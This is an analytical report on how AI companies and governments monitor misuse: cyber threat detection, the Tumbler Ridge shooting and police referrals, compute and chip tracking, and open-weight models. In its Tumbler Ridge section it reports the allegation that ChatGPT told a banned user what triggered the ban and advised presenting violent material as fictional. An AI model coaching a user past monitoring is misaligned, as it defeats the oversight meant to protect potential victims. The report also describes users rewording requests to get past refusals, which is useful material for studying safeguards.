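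Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, told the same hearing that the world has far more defenders than attackers. This worsens the base rate problem, because defenders are among the people a monitor is most likely to flag. Suppose a million accounts include ten attackers and 1,000 defenders. Even if a monitor flags all the attackers, half the defenders and no one else, only ten of its 510 flags, or one in 51, are correct.

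Trusted access is meant to tell the two groups apart. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. Both companies were working with federal agencies to give those agencies access. In the example above, if a company could verify 900 of the 1,000 professionals and set their flags aside, 50 false alarms would remain, and one flag in six would be real.

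Some hackers have good credentials, which weakens this approach. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese hacking group as computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. A member of the data-theft group claimed that two companies he had robbed and blackmailed had also paid him rewards for reporting security flaws. Anthropic has also seen criminals try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes and the outside firms that test its models.

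Checking permission for a particular job would be more informative than checking a person's profession. Penetration testers normally agree with their clients in advance which systems they may attack. An AI company could ask for that agreement and raise an alarm if the model started working on any other system. This would require more paperwork, and it would not suit researchers who have no client and look for flaws in widely used software. But it would have given Anthropic a way to test the Chinese group's claim to be working for its targets.

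Very little is known about the defenders these systems wrongly block. The threat reports give no figures for security researchers refused help, accounts closed by mistake or successful appeals. The low false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its biological classifiers is a poor guide to the rate for cyberattacks, because far fewer people ask a chatbot about dangerous viruses than use one to write and test software. A wrongful block can also do serious harm. Someone trying to expel an intruder from a hospital's network cannot wait several days for an appeal, while the intruder, if blocked, may have a second account ready.

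### What monitoring can offer defenders

The best argument for monitoring is that an AI company can see things nobody else can. Hackers who use Claude to plan an operation may reveal their targets, their tools and the data they have stolen. In the Russian case, Anthropic found more than 20 targets partly by reading the group's plans. A victim sees only the attack on its own network, and may not notice it. GCHQ and the FBI have used surveillance to warn organisations of attacks, and an AI company can give such warnings without intercepting internet traffic.

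Anthropic has also become more open since the criticism of its first report. In September 2026 it published indicators for several groups, including internet addresses and names of malicious software, so any organisation could search its own records for them. An organisation that finds an intruder this way benefits from the monitoring, even if it came too late for the original victim.

Early warning about software flaws could be even more valuable. The Chinese group with the student members used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and the search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. If Anthropic told the manufacturers, they could prevent attacks by fixing the flaws before hackers used them against anyone else. Anthropic said that it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but did not say whether the manufacturers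 had fixed these flaws.

OpenAI's February report shows how much a single account can reveal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on secret campaigns against the government's critics, which involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. This gave OpenAI intelligence that Western governments would have found it difficult to obtain by other means. ChatGPT refused when the same user asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it, so the refusal apparently prevented very little.

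Graham argued that the United States benefits when foreign hackers have to use American models, because American companies can then watch them. That benefit depends on the hackers having no good alternative. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese spies to use a private model, and suspected that the group wanted to be seen. The group may instead have chosen the most capable model available. In either case, monitoring a service is unlikely to find the hackers who most want to avoid attention.

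### Why the most restricted models had no recorded attacks

All the hackers in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and said that safeguards greatly reduced those two models' ability to do harmful cyber work.

Monitoring alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Anthropic monitored the other models too and often found hackers only after they had robbed someone. Restriction is a better explanation. Anthropic limits who may use Mythos, while Fable is open to the public but has classifiers that restrict what it will do. Those classifiers scan everyone's requests, so Fable's record could still be evidence for mass monitoring, but only for blocking requests as they arrive, not for finding hackers later and banning them.

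The restricted models were in demand. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed. This is the report's clearest example of prevention, and it came from restricting access to the model. Other hackers may not have tried very hard, since the older models were already good enough to help them rob dozens of organisations.

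The clean record could also be incomplete. Anthropic found one case of someone illicitly using its most capable models to train another model, so the restrictions were not perfect. A skilled hacker with a stolen key might have gone unnoticed. If Fable passes suspicious cyber requests to a weaker model, as it does with biology requests, some attempts to misuse Fable may be recorded as misuse of Opus.

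Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how many cyber requests it blocked on each model and how many accounts they came from. Many blocked attempts on Fable, followed by no known break-ins, would suggest that the classifiers were working. Very few blocked attempts would suggest that hackers had gone elsewhere or found ways to avoid detection.

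## Reporting dangerous chatbot users to the police

An AI company that catches a hacker can close the hacker's account and warn the targets. If a user talks about shooting people, closing the account doesn't prevent a shooting, and the company often doesn't know whom to warn. Telling the police may then be the only useful thing it can do. In June 2025, OpenAI considered reporting a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, but decided against it, and eight months later she killed eight people.

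### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canadian ministers that an automated system had detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

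On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school and shot herself. Officers arrived within two minutes of the first call, according to *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a statement from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in British Columbia. Police could hardly have responded faster, so preventing the deaths would have required a warning beforehand.

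After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, and gave it to the police.

Other details come from journalists and lawsuits, and no court has tested them. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the flagged messages included references to gun violence and that OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Some of the safety staff reportedly wanted to alert them.

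In September 2026 Mark Follman, a journalist at the American magazine *Mother Jones*, published the first account of the conversations themselves. He told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of them (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Follman reported that Van Rootselaar used her second account to tell ChatGPT that her first had been banned. The chatbot allegedly explained what had triggered the ban and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical. It sometimes refused her requests, but she could get round refusals by rewording them. On the day of the attack, she allegedly asked about the timing of past school shootings.

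Follman's article does not describe its sources (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). Another media report in November alleged that ChatGPT had also given the shooter advice on 3D-printed weapons accessories (summarised in Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). The RCMP says that every company it has asked for information has complied, so investigators can probably check these claims even though the public cannot.

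British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of its chatbot's interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and in September ordered the company to produce them. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### What went wrong

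OpenAI's software detected the first account eight months before the attack, but the company's follow-up was poor. Its system for catching banned users who return missed Van Rootselaar's second account. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, so it is not publicly known whether the software flagged what she wrote there. If Follman's report is accurate, ChatGPT also gave a banned user instructions for avoiding OpenAI's monitoring.

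The decision not to tell the police is harder to judge, partly because the police already knew a lot about her. According to CTV News, officers had visited her home several times and detained her under the Mental Health Act. Global News reported that they had seized guns from the home a couple of years earlier, but had to return them after someone successfully petitioned a court.

OpenAI apparently knew none of this, and there is no sign that the police knew what she had typed. Violent messages from someone with her history, in a home that had contained guns, are much more alarming than the same messages from a stranger. A referral would have added a second check, by police who could consider the messages alongside her history and the guns.

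Reporting Van Rootselaar to the police might still not have prevented the attack. MI5 already had files on some of the men who attacked London and Manchester in 2017. In Van Rootselaar's case, the police had already taken the obvious steps of detaining her and removing guns from the house. They said they had never seized the two weapons she was believed to have used, and did not know where the main gun at the school came from. A second search of the house might have missed it. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said OpenAI had a chance to alert the authorities and potentially prevent the tragedy. His claim is reasonable if it means only that a report might have prevented the attack.

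We would also need to know how many other users OpenAI banned in June 2025 for conversations like hers. If it banned a few dozen, the police could have checked them all, and failing to report them was a serious mistake. If it banned tens of thousands, someone would have had to pick her out, and the reasons for doing so might be obvious only in hindsight. O'Leary did not give ministers this number in her letter.

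### OpenAI's new threshold

OpenAI changed its rule from looking for credible and imminent planning to looking for a credible and imminent risk, which reviewers can find even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer Van Rootselaar's first account to the police if it discovered the account today.

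This suggests that OpenAI now interprets "imminent" quite loosely. Its staff reviewed the account eight months before the attack, and nothing made public so far shows that she had chosen a date by then. Outsiders therefore can't tell much from the published wording about whom the company will report.

OpenAI may have loosened its reporting rule before the attack. O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days after the shooting and said that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago". If the rule had already changed, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned, and might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. Global News asked when the changes took effect but had received no answer when it published its story.

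In March, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to send it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current process. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read anything flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and earlier activity, and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. Investigators then examine a small number of cases more deeply, using a structured risk assessment. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but police may visit someone who was referred by mistake before that person learns of the referral.

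If its staff see signs of acute distress, OpenAI can take the milder step of notifying parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. In April it was also planning to let adults nominate a trusted contact. A relative may know whether someone is joking, and a mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken call to the police. But relatives can also ignore a warning or be the people in danger, as in the case of Van Rootselaar, whose first victims were her family.

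### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic reported at least two users to the police in the late summer and autumn of 2026. The first claimed on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle, and he named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The user told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by 4 September.

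An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards had worked "as intended". But if the company believed the man might be about to kill its staff, more than three days was a long time to wait.

The second case began on 26 September, when a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and contacted the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that deputies arrested her at home without incident and that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

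Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so their messages were easier to classify than those of someone who only fantasises about violence. It is still unclear whether either was dangerous. The Florida arrest shows that a referral can lead to quick action, but an arrest for making a threat does not prove that the person would have attacked.

Monitoring might also help to create the offence it detects. The Florida law applies to written threats sent in a way that another person may view. A threat in a paper diary would not normally count, but one sent to a chatbot might, because the company's staff can read it.

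Anthropic's privacy policy allows but does not require it to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. This standard is much broader than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk to others. Brinsa, who writes about chatbot failures, complained that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides, how quickly they must act or what threshold they use.

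### Missing results and the contrast with child-abuse material

There appears to be no public count of how many violent users AI companies have reported, how often the police acted, or how many reports were mistaken. Journalists happened to discover the few known cases. To know whether referrals prevent attacks, researchers would need all three figures and a list of attackers who had used a chatbot but whom the company had not reported.

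OpenAI does publish a count of its reports of child-abuse material. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house that passes such reports to the police. The page also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in that period. Officials initiated those requests, so the count does not show how often OpenAI approached the police.

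Child-abuse material is much better suited to mass monitoring than threats are. Once investigators have identified an illegal image, software can compute its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and search for the same hash elsewhere. Possessing the image is itself a crime, so detection doesn't require working out what the user intends.

| | Known child-abuse images | Threats of violence |
|---|---|---|
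| What the software does | Compares a file with images already identified | Interprets the user's words |
| What a reviewer can confirm | That the image is illegal | That the user wrote the words, but often not whether they were serious |
| How common the crime is | Very common | Mass killings are very rare |
| OpenAI's count for January to June 2026 | 126,597 child-safety reports of all kinds | None published |

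New images are harder to detect because there is no fingerprint to match. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, as *The New York Times* reported the following year.

The European Commission's figures show a similar gap in accuracy between matching images and interpreting words. In a 2022 assessment of its proposed law on child abuse, the Commission cited an estimate that PhotoDNA, a widely used image-matching tool, makes about one false match in 50 billion. It also cited Microsoft's figure of 88% accuracy for software that detects adults grooming children in text conversations, so 12 of every 100 flagged conversations would not be grooming. Both figures came from people involved in developing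 the tools. The 88% figure would fall if grooming were rarer in ordinary conversations than in Microsoft's test data.

From 2021, a temporary European law allowed companies to scan private messages for child abuse and required companies and governments to supply figures on the results. The European Commission's first review, in December 2023, showed that companies had reported a great deal of material and that police had identified victims and offenders, but the Commission could not reliably tell how many of those successes came from the scanning. Governments kept records in different ways, and many could not connect a conviction or a rescued child to the report that started the case. Companies also measured their errors differently. The Commission could not reach a firm conclusion about whether the benefits were proportionate to the intrusion.

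Even reports about child abuse are often wrong or unusable. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 of them in 2024 and found that only about half concerned anything criminal under German law. Reports of threats will probably be wrong or unusable more often, since reviewers have to predict what someone will do. Their value will be even harder to establish unless police record the outcome of each one from the start.

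### Lawsuits and proposed laws

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police, and Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to Ali in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. On 21 September, British Columbia sued Altman and OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco.

The province wants damages for the cost of recovering from the attack and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that the company's leaders failed to act, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). More than 30 survivors and victims' families had already sued. OpenAI says it followed its threshold at the time, which may be true but doesn't show that the threshold was reasonable.

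No Canadian law clearly required OpenAI to make a report. Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the law should require such reports. She points out that banks must report signs of money laundering and health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients, whereas AI companies set their own thresholds for reporting and face no penalty for getting them wrong.

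The Canadian government's bill stops short of this. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The operator would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide when to notify the police, and how many times it has notified them.

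The bill's chatbot rules would not require companies to notify the police, but they would let the government add measures for these emergencies by regulation. The new regulator could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, an alliance of law firms. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee was still examining the bill in early December, when its sponsor, Marc Miller, defended it by citing Tumbler Ridge.

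Counting referrals would be an improvement, but the bill does not require data on what the police found. A company that sent 5,000 useless reports would give the regulator the same total as one that sent 5,000 excellent ones. The government could fix this by having the police return a short result for each report, such as "no risk found", "already known" or "weapon seized".

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life. It is less clear whether this covers private conversations with a chatbot. American federal law requires online companies to report child-abuse material they discover, but does not require them to look for it. It has traditionally allowed companies to disclose information about threats to life, but not required them to.

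### Why liability encourages too many reports

A company decides whether to report a user by comparing the costs to itself. Let *q* be the chance that the user will attack someone, *L* the amount the company would lose in court if it had stayed silent, and *c* the cost to the company of making a report. It saves money by reporting whenever

q × L > c

Without any liability, *L* is close to zero, so the company has little financial reason to report anyone. This supports Giansante's view that the current system favours inaction. But if a court could award $100 million and a report costs the company $1,000, the company would have a financial reason to report anyone with more than a one in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack. If the police spent ten hours on each report near that threshold, they would spend about a million hours for every real attacker. The company would not count those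 hours, or the fear and embarrassment of innocent users, when deciding whom to report.

Banks have faced this problem for decades, because they can be fined heavily for missing suspicious transactions but are rarely punished for reporting innocent ones. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models the result. In his model, higher fines eventually lead banks to report so many weak cases that investigators cannot find the strong ones. He found that American evidence fitted this pattern, since banks reported many more transactions while prosecutions for money laundering fell. He suggested remedies that included lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

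American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, police and other agencies followed up only about 4% of its members' reports. The banks had an interest in showing the rules to be wasteful, and the figure excludes cases where investigators used a report without contacting the bank. In a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used reports filed under the banking rules in their investigations.

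Banks' reports can still be useful when banks over-report, because they go into a searchable database. An unremarkable report may help years later, when the police investigate the same person for something else. But a warning about a possible shooting has to reach the right officer quickly, which is much harder if it arrives with thousands of others. Storing the weak warnings for later would also create a police database of people who had once said something frightening to a chatbot.

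In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist warns that a duty to report chatbot users to the police could spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. He would first require companies to publish their reporting standards and annual totals, and have the government write common standards if the published ones proved too strict. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, adds that mandatory reporting relies on a last resort, when safer design might prevent the situation from arising.

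A duty to report could also stop people from talking. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, and many states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared states and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. He suggested that patients might hide violent thoughts, or that therapists might avoid treating dangerous people. States differ in many other ways, so his estimate is far from conclusive. A chatbot is also not a therapist, and if Follman's report is right, ChatGPT did not calm Van Rootselaar down. But a user who fears a visit from the police can switch chatbots much more easily than a patient can switch therapists.

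One compromise is to put specialists between the companies and the police. Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide which ones the police should see. If those experts could also check police records, they might notice a case like Van Rootselaar's without sending officers to everyone who writes something violent. They would need a limit on how many cases companies could send them, or they would be flooded with weak reports just as the police would have been.

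## Monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic can read what people type into their models because they operate them. A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, usually can't see what its customers do with them, but it knows who is paying and how many chips they use. Some researchers and governments want providers to check and report customers who use a lot of computing power, which is needed to train or run AI models.

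Monitoring computing power is attractive because training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. No ordinary customer uses so many at once, so a company training such a model stands out. Terrorists, by contrast, can behave normally, which is one reason Jonas and Harper objected to searching for them by their behaviour.

### What a cloud provider can see

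For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what they already know about their customers.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
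| Activity across the system | Power use, traffic between computers | Yes | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Activity on each chip | How busy the chip and its memory are | Sometimes | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | No, by design | It is already hidden |

These records can show that a customer is probably training a large model. During training, the chips stay busy almost constantly, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. In one experiment, software used such measurements to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that real customers' work would be more varied than the test data, which researchers had mostly generated themselves. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent company to a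 regulator.

That error rate matters more when the provider checks more customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, and 50 of them rent enough chips to train a frontier model. If the software wrongly flags 5% of harmless customers, checking everyone produces about 50,000 false alarms, while checking only those 50 produces two or three, which the provider can clear up by telephone.

A cloud provider can't tell what a customer's work is for. Its bills show only how much work the computers did, whereas telephone metadata at least shows whom a suspect called. A model that designs medicines and one that designs toxins could use the same chips for the same number of hours. The provider can ask what the work is for, but it has no easy way to check the answer, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

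### Know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that compute providers check their customers as banks do. Before a customer's total use passed a threshold, the provider would have to verify the identity of the customer, its directors and its ultimate owners. The customer would also have to explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for. The provider would report customers who showed warning signs from a government list, such as unexplained funding or strong links to a country of concern.

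Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached in 2023. Their scheme should therefore cost far less than the banking rules, which also cover ordinary customers. By one estimate, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

After American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers avoided the reports by splitting their payments into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly stay below a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several providers.

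Heim and colleagues proposed measuring how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total, to detect developers who split a training run between providers. Suppose a developer needs 40,000 chips for 90 days and moves the half-trained model between six providers, spending 15 days with each. Each provider supplies only a sixth of the total compute but can see that the customer is using 40,000 chips at once. Splitting the run among many small accounts that work simultaneously is harder because the chips need fast connections to one another.

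Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to keep records of compute use, use those records to check developers' statements, and refuse service to developers who broke the rules. Some companies could end up checking themselves or their partners, since several of the largest providers develop AI or have close partnerships with companies that do. Both proposals would extend the rules to a company's use of its own data centres, but a regulator would then need to verify what the company reported.

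The threshold would also need regular revision, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability as they find more efficient methods. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 40,000 chips to train would take only 2,500 after four years. Detecting such models would require lowering the threshold and checking many more customers, most of them harmless.

### Records kept by the chips

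Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that could withstand cheating even by a government. Software built into each chip would occasionally save the piece of the model in its memory. The developer would record the whole training process, including data and settings. An inspector could then check that repeating the recorded training would produce the saved piece. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

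The inspector would only have to examine a random sample of chips. If a secret training run used 1% of a company's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Random sampling is a poor way to find a lone hacker among chatbot accounts, but it works well here because a large training run leaves traces on thousands of chips.

Shavit's system could reveal much more than a cloud bill does, including whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, but it would be much harder to build. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many of them without the necessary security features. Shavit described the paper as a high-level design that depended on solving several open technical problems.

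### Laws and bills in late 2026

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could allow a foreigner to train certain large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The department could also have barred particular foreign customers, according to the National Law Review. American customers would not have faced these checks.

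The department does not appear to have finalised the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, although the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a narrower bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, would have the department write rules for finding out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres.

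The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is mainly about China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop companies from getting round export controls by renting chips in third countries.

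Data centres can hardly follow this rule without finding out who owns their large customers, so the rule creates a limited know-your-customer duty. But the duty depends on a company's nationality and doesn't require anyone to look for dangerous projects. It would not cover a terrorist group with a front company in Europe.

Congress was also close to requiring checks on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports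 that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, along with a measure against Chinese companies' remote use of chips, but neither was law yet.

The department could choose between inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. Signals can show roughly where a chip is because data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a message within two milliseconds, it can be no more than 200 kilometres from the computer that sent it. Its owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. The test assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret identifying code onto another machine nearby.

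The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions that location checks had already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips by May.

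On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations partly from communication delays. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start. Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a research centre's estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but might not be enough to distinguish it from the nearest part of Malaysia.

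Inspections could identify the exact building, but only if the owner can't prepare for them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) pointed out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't say they must be random. A smuggler who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by ordering surprise visits.

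None of these American measures would create the training records that Shavit proposed. Checking a chip's location can expose smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing, and a customer on another continent may be using it.

### Why misuse is too small to notice

A government that monitored computing power could learn that an unknown company, or a foreign army using a front company, was building a powerful model. Officials could then ask about its security and safety tests before anyone used it. However, the largest American developers are already known, and no government has yet run such a scheme long enough to show what it would find.

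The hackers and scientists in Anthropic's misuse report used an existing model, which takes far less compute than training one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run would take about 60,000 H100 chips 90 days at 34% of their maximum speed. An H100 is usually rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which suggests that about 38,000 chips would be enough. Very few customers could use even that many chips for 90 days.

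Now suppose that a plotter asks an existing model 50 questions a day for 30 days. Each question and answer together contain 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so he uses three million tokens. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters at a time, his month of questions takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

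The training run is about 170 million times larger.

| Use | Operations | Time on H100 chips at 34% of maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training run at the order's general threshold | 10²⁶ | 82 million chip-hours |
| Training run at its lower threshold for biological models | 10²³ | 82,000 chip-hours |
| One person's month of questions | 6 × 10¹⁷ | Half a chip-hour |

In practice, chips usually run a trained model less efficiently than they train one, so the plotter might need several chip-hours rather than half a chip-hour. Hacking software that ran all day might use a thousand times as much computing power as the plotter, and the training run would still be more than 100,000 times larger.

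If this plotter used an ordinary chatbot, a cloud provider wouldn't see him, because its customer would be the AI company and his questions would be a tiny part of that company's bill. If he rented eight chips and ran a model himself for two hours a day, he would use 480 chip-hours in a month. The provider would see his name and payment details, but many students and small businesses would have similar bills. A threshold low enough to include him would include them too, and the billing data wouldn't show who was planning an attack.

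Specialised biological models fall between these extremes. The 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A hundred chips could reach that threshold in about five weeks, so it would cover many more laboratories and companies. The provider can't see whether the data are biological, so it would have to rely on the developer to say so, and a group planning a weapon would have a strong reason to lie.

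Egan and Heim recognised these limits, writing that some existing models raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing much compute, and that covering every model would gather too much information to be useful. Their scheme also excluded the compute used to run models. They intended it to help governments supervise the development of frontier models and enforce export controls, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it catches poisoners. But policymakers shouldn't count on it to stop the misuse of models that anyone can already obtain.

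### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Users don't need an account that the developer could ban, and the developer never receives their conversations, so it can't scan or report them. Many open-weight models refuse dangerous requests, but a user can retrain the model to comply, using far less compute than the developer needed to build it.

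A cloud provider still has billing records for a user who rents a machine, but there may be no outside company to monitor one who owns it. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which would put off many people working alone, but smaller ones run on a good home computer.

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The weaker models may still be dangerous. Claude Opus 4, which greatly improved participants' plans in Anthropic's biological weapons trial, came out in May 2025. If open-weight models are less than a year behind, some of those available by the end of 2026 probably have similar general abilities. They might be less helpful with weapons, because a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but Anthropic can't control whether other developers do this by monitoring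 Claude.

A surveillance system in Mali shows how little a ban can do once the work has moved elsewhere. According to Anthropic, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collected call records, text messages and voice calls, and could use an AI model to write a dossier on any telephone number. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from the dossier feature at the operator's request.

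The finished platform ran local AI models on the customer's own premises. Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted his design work, but the agency had already installed the platform and could keep using it. Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies would not have helped, because the platform did not need one.

However, the consultant had relied on Claude for most of the engineering. The local models could write dossiers, but he apparently preferred a stronger, monitored model for the harder job of building the system. Anthropic therefore had a chance to stop him before he finished. It did not say when it first noticed him, so it is unclear whether faster detection could have prevented the platform from being installed.

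### Raising costs and buying time

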